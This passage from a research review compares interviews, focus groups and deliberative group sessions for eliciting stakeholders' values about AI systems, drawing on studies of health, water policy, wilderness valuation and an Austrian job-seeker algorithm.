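Developers can also instruct an AI facilitator to be neutral. The rules in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) forbid the program to argue for or against a policy, praise or criticise a participant's position, or try to make anyone less extreme. These rules would suit human facilitators too, but a facilitator could follow all of them and still repeat one person's unusual proposal until the group takes it seriously. To detect this, organisers would also need to run some groups without a facilitator and compare their decisions with those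 of the facilitated groups.

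## Studies that compare the methods directly

Several studies have compared interviews and group discussions. Most concern health, water or nature rather than AI, and they measure ideas, disclosures or prices rather than values. Their results often seem to conflict, partly because some researchers count output per session, others per person, and others per hour of work.

### Ideas per session and per person

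*Comparing focus groups and individual interviews* (Guest, Namey and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina, to either one of 40 focus groups (310 men) or an individual interview (40 men). The same person conducted every session and asked the same 13 questions, according to *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*, a blog post by FHI 360, the research organisation where some of the researchers worked.

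In answer to one question, about the most common health problems in Durham's African American community, the men named 36 different problems. The interviews produced 31 of these and the focus groups 32, which is nearly the same number per session (0.78 and 0.80). Per person, the interviews produced 0.78 problems and the focus groups 0.10. Guest and colleagues concluded that interviews are more effective per person at producing a broad range of items.

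The per-person figure is unfair to the groups because it mostly reflects the number of participants, and nearly eight times as many men took part in the groups as in the interviews. Both methods had nearly exhausted the list of 36 problems. Naming all 36 would have given the groups a score of only 36/310, or 0.12 per person, while the 40 interviewees could have reached 0.90. Individual interviews with 310 men would also have scored at most 0.12 if the men had named no other problems.

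Groups may not be as good as interviews for the same number of people. Researchers could test this by picking five of the 40 groups at random, about 39 men in total, and counting the problems those groups named. If they named 20, a developer who can recruit only 40 patients should interview them separately, but if they named 30, five group sessions would do almost as well as 40 interviews.

In a trial for *Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online*, one researcher held 48 interviews and 24 focus groups (123 women) about risks during pregnancy. The analysts identified 85 themes, all of which appeared in both the interviews and the focus groups. With that many sessions, the choice of method made little difference to the range of themes. AI developers rarely hold 24 focus groups, though, so they need to know how the methods compare in much smaller studies.

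### Disclosing something sensitive

Guest and colleagues also counted the sessions in which men volunteered sensitive information about their own lives, such as something illegal or stigmatised. All ten sensitive topics they identified came up in more groups than interviews, and two came up only in groups. The difference was statistically significant for four topics. Mental illness, for instance, came up in 15 of the 40 groups and six of the 40 interviews.

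A group has more people who might disclose something than an interview does, so these counts don't clearly favor groups. Six of 40 interviewees, or 15%, spoke about mental illness. If one man spoke about it in each of the 15 groups, that is 15 of 310 men, or about 5%. The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted sessions and several men in one group may have spoken about it.

A simple calculation allows for the size of the groups. If each man has a probability p of disclosing something, and being in a group makes no difference, the expected share of groups with at least one disclosure is:

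1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of men in a group

With p = 0.15 and an average of 7.75 men per group, this gives 72%, or about 29 of the 40 groups. Only 15 groups had such a disclosure, which suggests that a man was less likely to mention mental illness in a group than alone. But six interviews are too few to estimate p reliably. If p were actually 0.07, the expected number would be about 17 groups, close to the 15 observed. The calculation also assumes that the men didn't influence each other, whereas FHI 360's post suggests that one man's disclosure may make others more comfortable speaking.

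Whether a developer should count sessions or people depends on what it wants to find out. If a hospital wants to know whether any nurses ignore alerts at night, it needs only one nurse to say so, and each group session includes several who might. To find out how common this is, the hospital should ask nurses one at a time.

The interviewer was a white woman, and a Black man may have felt differently about talking to her alone than with several other Black men present. The individual interviews might have brought out more with a Black male interviewer. Using the same interviewer for every session made the comparison fairer, but it also means the trial can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the interviewer.

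An earlier study, *Statistical analysis of sensitive topics in group and individual interviews* (Kaplowitz, 2000), found the opposite. In it, 97 residents of a lagoon region in Yucatán, Mexico, took part in 12 focus groups or 19 interviews about the mangroves they share. A professional moderator used the same discussion guide in every session. Socially sensitive topics were 18 times more likely to come up in the interviews than in the focus groups. Group size can't explain this, since larger groups should have had more chances for a topic to come up.

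One possible reason is that the people around the lagoon depended on the same resource and might have to deal with each other after the session. If the men in Durham were mostly strangers, they risked less by speaking openly. Another possible reason is that Guest and colleagues counted personal experiences, while Kaplowitz counted sensitive topics of discussion. A hospital ward is probably more like the lagoon, since a nurse will see the other participants again on the next shift.

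*Improving Economic Valuation Studies by Using Qualitative Methods* (Kaplowitz, 1997), a dissertation on the same fieldwork, found that focus groups from different communities gave substantially similar information. The interviews gave different information from the focus groups, and they also differed from one community to another. This may be partly because group discussion evens out individual differences. Kaplowitz suggests using focus groups to learn about people's general concerns and vocabulary, and interviews to check those findings and explore sensitive or controversial matters. *Do focus groups and individual interviews reveal the same information* (Kaplowitz and Hoehn, 2001) also concluded that one method can't replace the other, because they yielded different information about the natural resources people used.

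### When people speak up in a group

*Comparing focus group and individual responses on sensitive topics* (2010), a study of water policy in Phoenix, Arizona, may help explain the conflicting results. It compares focus groups with questionnaires that people filled in themselves, using 55 participants involved in water decisions. They gave similar answers in both formats when a topic was only moderately sensitive. On very sensitive topics, they volunteered less in groups if they had no good reason to risk other members' disapproval, but more if they could exchange important information or solve a pressing problem.

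*Focusing on Higher Quality Focus Groups*, a poster from the same project by Gartin, Wutich and colleagues (2008), gives figures that appear to be average percentages of all statements. The participants were judging a computer model, so their situation resembled that of doctors judging hospital software.

| Topic | Questionnaires | Focus groups |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model is scientifically adequate | 3.1 | 0.9 |
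| Whether Phoenix's water system could break down | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| How politics and industry make water decisions unpredictable | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Doctors who doubt a model's accuracy may keep quiet in front of colleagues, especially if they aren't sure they understand the statistics. But they might speak freely about how budget cuts make alerts hard to act on, because others in the room can help or have had the same problem.

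The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred people's reasons for speaking from the pattern of results and didn't test them by giving only some groups a reason to speak. The coders' agreement on all three topics was also at the lower end for this project, with a kappa of 0.657. A written questionnaire is more private than an interview, so the study doesn't show what people would have told an interviewer.

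The online trial found that how a group meets also matters. *Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online* included groups that met in person, by video, in a live text chat and on a message board. When the researcher asked participants how the Zika virus, which can harm a fetus, affected their personal views on abortion, at least one person expressed a dissenting opinion in one of the six in-person groups, half of the video groups and nearly all the groups in the two text formats.

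Nobody in the in-person groups declined to answer the question. An organiser could easily have thought five of those groups were unanimous, though some women may have disagreed without saying so. The finding is based on one question and 24 groups, and the researchers advise caution because they made many comparisons. Still, a hospital that wants a junior nurse to contradict a consultant could try a text discussion, preferably without names.

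Women in the video groups reported less comfort and rapport than those in the other groups, and 23% said the format made them less willing to share. One said that seeing the other participants made her more nervous about being open. Video was also the most expensive format, excluding travel, at $732 more per group than meeting in person. Text groups produced far fewer words than spoken groups but about as many themes, so transcript length is a poor measure of how many themes a session produced.

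### What counts as an hour

*Participatory methods used in the evaluation of medical devices* (Woudstra, Tummers and colleagues, 2024) compared focus groups, interviews and a survey in one project. The project concerned an instrument that removes blood from the brain through a small opening in the skull after a haemorrhage. The researchers were preparing a clinical trial of the surgery and wanted the views of patients and their relatives, healthcare professionals, and policy experts. They randomly assigned the people they invited to one of the three methods.

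The focus groups took one evening. Patients and relatives, professionals, and policy experts first met separately for 45 minutes. They then split into two mixed groups for another 45 minutes to discuss what the separate groups had said. The interviews also had two rounds, and most interviews lasted about an hour. In the second round, the interviewer shared other people's views without naming them and asked participants to react. Only 11 of the 17 interviewees took part in that round.

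| | Focus groups | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 17 | 43 |
| Themes | 34 | 58 | 42 |
| Themes that no other method produced | 4 | 19 | 9 |
| Researchers' hours | 95 | 315 | 81 |
| Themes per researcher hour | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

The interviews produced the most themes, but the groups produced twice as many per hour of the researchers' work. In Klünder's study of explanation needs, interviews produced more per hour than focus groups. The results differ largely because the studies counted different hours. Woudstra and colleagues counted the time researchers spent preparing, holding and analysing the sessions, but not the participants' time. Klünder counted everyone's time in the session, but not the time spent on analysis.

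Woudstra and colleagues give session lengths and participant numbers, from which the time each method took can be roughly estimated. The 18 people in the groups spent an hour and a half each, or 27 hours in total, and the 28 interviews took about 28 hours of participants' time. The moderators spent 3.75 hours in the five group sessions, while the interviewer spent about 28 hours interviewing.

| Hours counted | Themes per hour, focus groups | Themes per hour, interviews |
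|---|---|---|
| All the researchers' work | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| The researchers' work without transcribing | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Everyone's time in the sessions | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Participants' time in the sessions | 1.3 | 2.1 |

By Klünder's measure, the two methods did about equally well in the surgical project, but the interviews did much better if only the participants' time is counted. Klünder's own results also depend on whose time is counted. In the sessions without a taxonomy, the focus group did worse than the interviews by Klünder's measure, but it named about 41 distinct needs for each hour the moderator spent in the session, while the interviews produced about 25 for each hour of the interviewer's time.

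Developers should therefore decide whether researchers' or participants' time is scarcer before they compare methods. A small company with one researcher and plenty of willing users has reason to hold group sessions. A hospital that has to take nurses off the ward for the study should care more about participants' hours, and interviews use fewer of them.

Transcribing took 140 of the 315 hours for the interviews and 19 of the 95 for the groups. Software can now do much of this work, so the advantage of groups is probably smaller than Woudstra and colleagues found. Excluding transcribing time, the groups produced about 35% more themes per researcher hour instead of twice as many. However, somebody still has to check the transcripts, and the interviews have far more to check.

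It is also uncertain how much of the difference in themes came from the method. The interview recordings ran to about 28 hours and the group recordings to less than four, and Woudstra and colleagues attribute the extra themes to the extra time. The interviewees also included more neurosurgeons, four of 17 compared with one of the 18 people in the groups. Many of the themes that came up only in interviews were about the planned trial, such as which patients should take part, and surgeons are likely to have opinions about that. One researcher conducted all the interviews and coded the answers from all three methods, though he discussed the coding with two colleagues.

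### Themes that several kinds of stakeholder raise

Woudstra and colleagues also calculated the share of themes raised by at least two of their three types of stakeholder. In the focus groups, this share rose from 16% in the separate sessions to 35% in the mixed ones. In the interviews, it rose from 25% to 58%. The interviews therefore produced a higher share of common themes, even though the participants never met.

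The interviewer brought this about by passing on people's views. In the second round, 80% of the exchanges were about other participants' opinions. If he told a patient what a surgeon thought about consent, and the patient responded, consent became a shared theme, meaning one that different people talked about, whether or not they agreed. Interviews can therefore give people a chance to answer each other's arguments, but only if the interviewer returns for a second round.

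Participants in the mixed focus groups expressed agreement or support in about a quarter of their contributions, while the interviews consisted almost entirely of questions and answers. Woudstra and colleagues conclude that focus groups are useful for bringing views together, especially when participants already mostly agree. But group members may express agreement just to be polite, as the abortion question in the online trial suggests. It is also easier to reject an anonymous view passed on by an interviewer than a remark from a surgeon in the same meeting.

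In the survey, 21% of the themes were shared by more than one kind of stakeholder, and all of these came from questions with fixed answers, not from the open text boxes. The list of answers may itself have produced the overlap, as can happen with other fixed lists.

### Paying for wilderness

The studies so far compare interviews with ordinary focus groups. Lienhoop and MacMillan (2007), in *Contingent Valuation*, come closer to testing deliberation. They asked people in Iceland to put a price on plans for hydroelectric dams in a wilderness area. Those who wanted the dams said how much they would pay for the benefits, and those who didn't said how much compensation they would need for losing the wilderness. Such prices are only a rough guide to values, but people have to weigh one thing against another to set them.

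Sixty-two people answered in individual interviews, and another 53 attended one of six "Market Stall" meetings. In a Market Stall, participants read about the plans, discuss them with each other and a moderator, and then write down their prices privately. Both groups got the same folder of information.

| | Market Stall | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed disengaged | 5.7% | 46.8% |
| Gave no price | 22.6% | 37.1% |
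| Protested against the question | 3.8% | 16.1% |
| Felt they had too much information | 0% | 37% |
| Median payment for the dams' benefits (krona) | 12,500 | 4,000 |
| Median compensation for lost wilderness (krona) | 50,000 | 25,500 |

The two methods differed in more than discussion, although Lienhoop and MacMillan write that they kept everything else the same. They recruited the Market Stall participants in advance, paid them and met them at a university, but approached the interviewees in parks and airport waiting areas. Someone waiting for a flight has good reasons to skim a folder about rivers and rare plants, and might have done better in a quiet room with an appointment. The researchers also judged for themselves who was disengaged, and counted time pressure and interruptions by mobile phones as signs of it.

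The study is therefore better evidence for giving people time, comfort and payment than for having them talk in groups. This is still useful to developers, because an interviewer can provide all three. A nurse who has five minutes between patients will probably give a worse answer than one whose hospital has arranged cover for an hour.

Lienhoop and MacMillan also found that income and the strength of people's opinions explained about half of the variation in the compensation that Market Stall participants asked for, but almost none of it in the interviews. They take this as a sign that the Market Stall answers were more valid. They may be right, but each analysis used four explanatory variables and fewer than 25 people, and they found no significant model for the amounts people were willing to pay.

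Fewer refusals are not always an improvement. Economists need a price from everybody, so they treat a refusal to name one as a problem. But some people refuse because they think no amount of money could make up for the loss of a wilderness. That is an important answer for a developer who wants to know people's values, and a procedure that persuades such people to name a figure could hide it. Similarly, a patient who refuses to say how many false alarms would justify giving up privacy may mean that privacy shouldn't be traded at all.

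Group discussion doesn't always raise the amount people say they would pay. Lienhoop and MacMillan cite an earlier study of wild geese in which the Market Stall produced lower average payments than interviews. They suggest that people already knew more about geese, and that group members took their own budgets more seriously. Both explanations came after the results, so it would be hard to predict which way a discussion about an unfamiliar AI system would move people.

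### Votes on an AI system, alone and in groups

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) made the closest comparison on an AI system in *Better Together?*. They asked 43 people in Austria whether the public employment agency should use an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. The algorithm was real, but the agency put it on hold in 2021 and never used it. It based its predictions on a person's work history, age, education, nationality and other characteristics, and counsellors would have used the predictions to decide what support to offer.

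Thirty-one people took part in eight groups, and 12 took part alone. They were job counsellors, job-seekers and people with no direct stake in the system. All read a mock newspaper article and voted privately on whether to introduce the system. They could then consult 36 printed explanations of its data, calculations, use and purpose, and answered four questions about a fictional job-seeker. The groups also discussed the system and made a joint decision. Everyone then voted privately again.

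The group sessions were more like value deliberations than ordinary focus groups are, because people voted before and after them, but nobody asked the participants to name values. The people who took part alone serve as a comparison group, which Pigmans's deliberations lacked.

| | In favour before | In favour after | Changed their vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| In groups (31 people) | 10 | 11 | 11 |
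| Alone (12 people) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

About a third of the people in groups changed their votes, compared with a sixth of those who worked alone. The discussion may have caused the difference, but with only 12 people working alone, it could easily be chance. In the groups, six people moved towards the system and five moved away from it, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the totals.

In one group, a participant argued that the algorithm favoured men and counted caring duties only against women. Three of the four members, including this participant, switched from supporting the system to opposing it. One person noticed something in the explanations that the others could check, which is what organisers hope for from a deliberation. But Schmude and colleagues point out that the discussion might have gone differently if the same persuasive person had argued for the system.

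A group of retired people moved the other way, towards supporting the system, with less argument. One said that the system would come whether they liked it or not. Another agreed to say yes because she wanted an overall solution, not because she had changed her mind. A third said yes while "leaning towards 'no'". All four supported the system in the private vote afterwards.

That last vote is hard to interpret. Two members had just explained that their public votes didn't reflect their opinions, yet their secret votes matched their public ones. They may have wanted to be consistent with the group's decision. Organisers can reduce this problem by holding the second private vote after the discussion but before any joint decision, as Pigmans does.

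Joint decisions can also go against the views of most of a group's members. In one group of five job-seekers, four privately supported the algorithm before the discussion and three still did afterwards, but the group decided against it. A developer who recorded only the joint decision would have reported that these job-seekers rejected the algorithm.

People working alone did better on the factual questions. Many worked out the fictional job-seeker's exact score, which no group did. They also asked for at least as many explanations as whole groups did. But they had 20 minutes for the questions while the groups had 15, and 11 of the 12 people working alone had been to university, compared with about half of those in groups. Several said they missed hearing other people's views.

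The groups of job-seekers had the most trouble. One member said, "I'm too stupid for that," and another had nothing to say because others had already said everything. Groups of job counsellors and trainers who knew and trusted each other worked together much better. So the people the system would have affected most got the least from the group sessions. It might have been better to interview them individually first, with simpler explanations, and then hold a group discussion once they felt able to argue about the system.

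### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested interviews, focus groups and value deliberation on the same AI system. Schmude and colleagues compare two formats and measure understanding and votes. The studies by Klünder and by Woudstra and colleagues include surveys but not deliberation, and neither is about the values an AI system should follow.

Recent AI projects tend to combine methods instead of comparing them. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), researchers interviewed participants with open questions first and then showed them 14 values on cards. They also held two focus groups, one with nine people, mostly care staff and therapists, and one with three residents and a member of the care staff. Asking the open questions before showing the cards was sensible. In the second focus group, however, residents may not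 have felt free to criticise their care in front of an employee.

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes six workshops short enough for a hospital lunch break. Participants start with open questions and later set minimum standards of transparency for five scenarios. They set the standards again after learning what transparency tools can and can't do, and the organisers use this second set to choose priorities. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), people keep a diary of occasions when an AI system didn't act as they wanted, then meet in a small group to discuss the values at stake. The diary gives them real cases to talk about and lets each person think alone before the discussion.

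Such combinations may well work better than any single method, but they can't show which method was responsible for the result. If the care robot researchers had randomly assigned similar people to the interviews or the focus groups, their project could also have compared the two methods with little extra work. Guest and colleagues did this in Durham, testing the methods while collecting information about men's health.

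Until someone does the same for an AI system, developers must rely on research on other subjects. The table sorts the main findings by the seven criteria for comparing methods. The last column covers the Market Stall meetings and the group votes on the employment algorithm, which are the nearest substitutes for value deliberation.

| Criterion | Interviews | Focus groups | Deliberating groups |
|---|---|---|---|
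| Range of ideas | More themes with similar numbers of people (58 against 34) | The same range as interviews in large studies, but with many more people | Not compared |
| Depth of reasons | More detail about the planned surgical trial | Less time for each person to explain | Market Stall participants read more carefully, but in better conditions |
| Willingness to disclose | Much better in Yucatán | Better per session in Durham, probably worse per person | Not compared |
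| Exchange between stakeholders | Possible if the interviewer passes on views in a second round | Direct, but people may hide disagreement | Direct, and one argument was followed by three changed votes |
| Change of view | 2 of 12 people working alone changed their votes | Not measured | 11 of 31 people changed their votes |
| Time | 315 researcher hours for 17 people | 95 researcher hours for 18 people | Not measured |
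| Usefulness to designers | Most useful for planning the surgical trial, in the researchers' judgement | Better suited to reaching a quick joint decision | Not compared |
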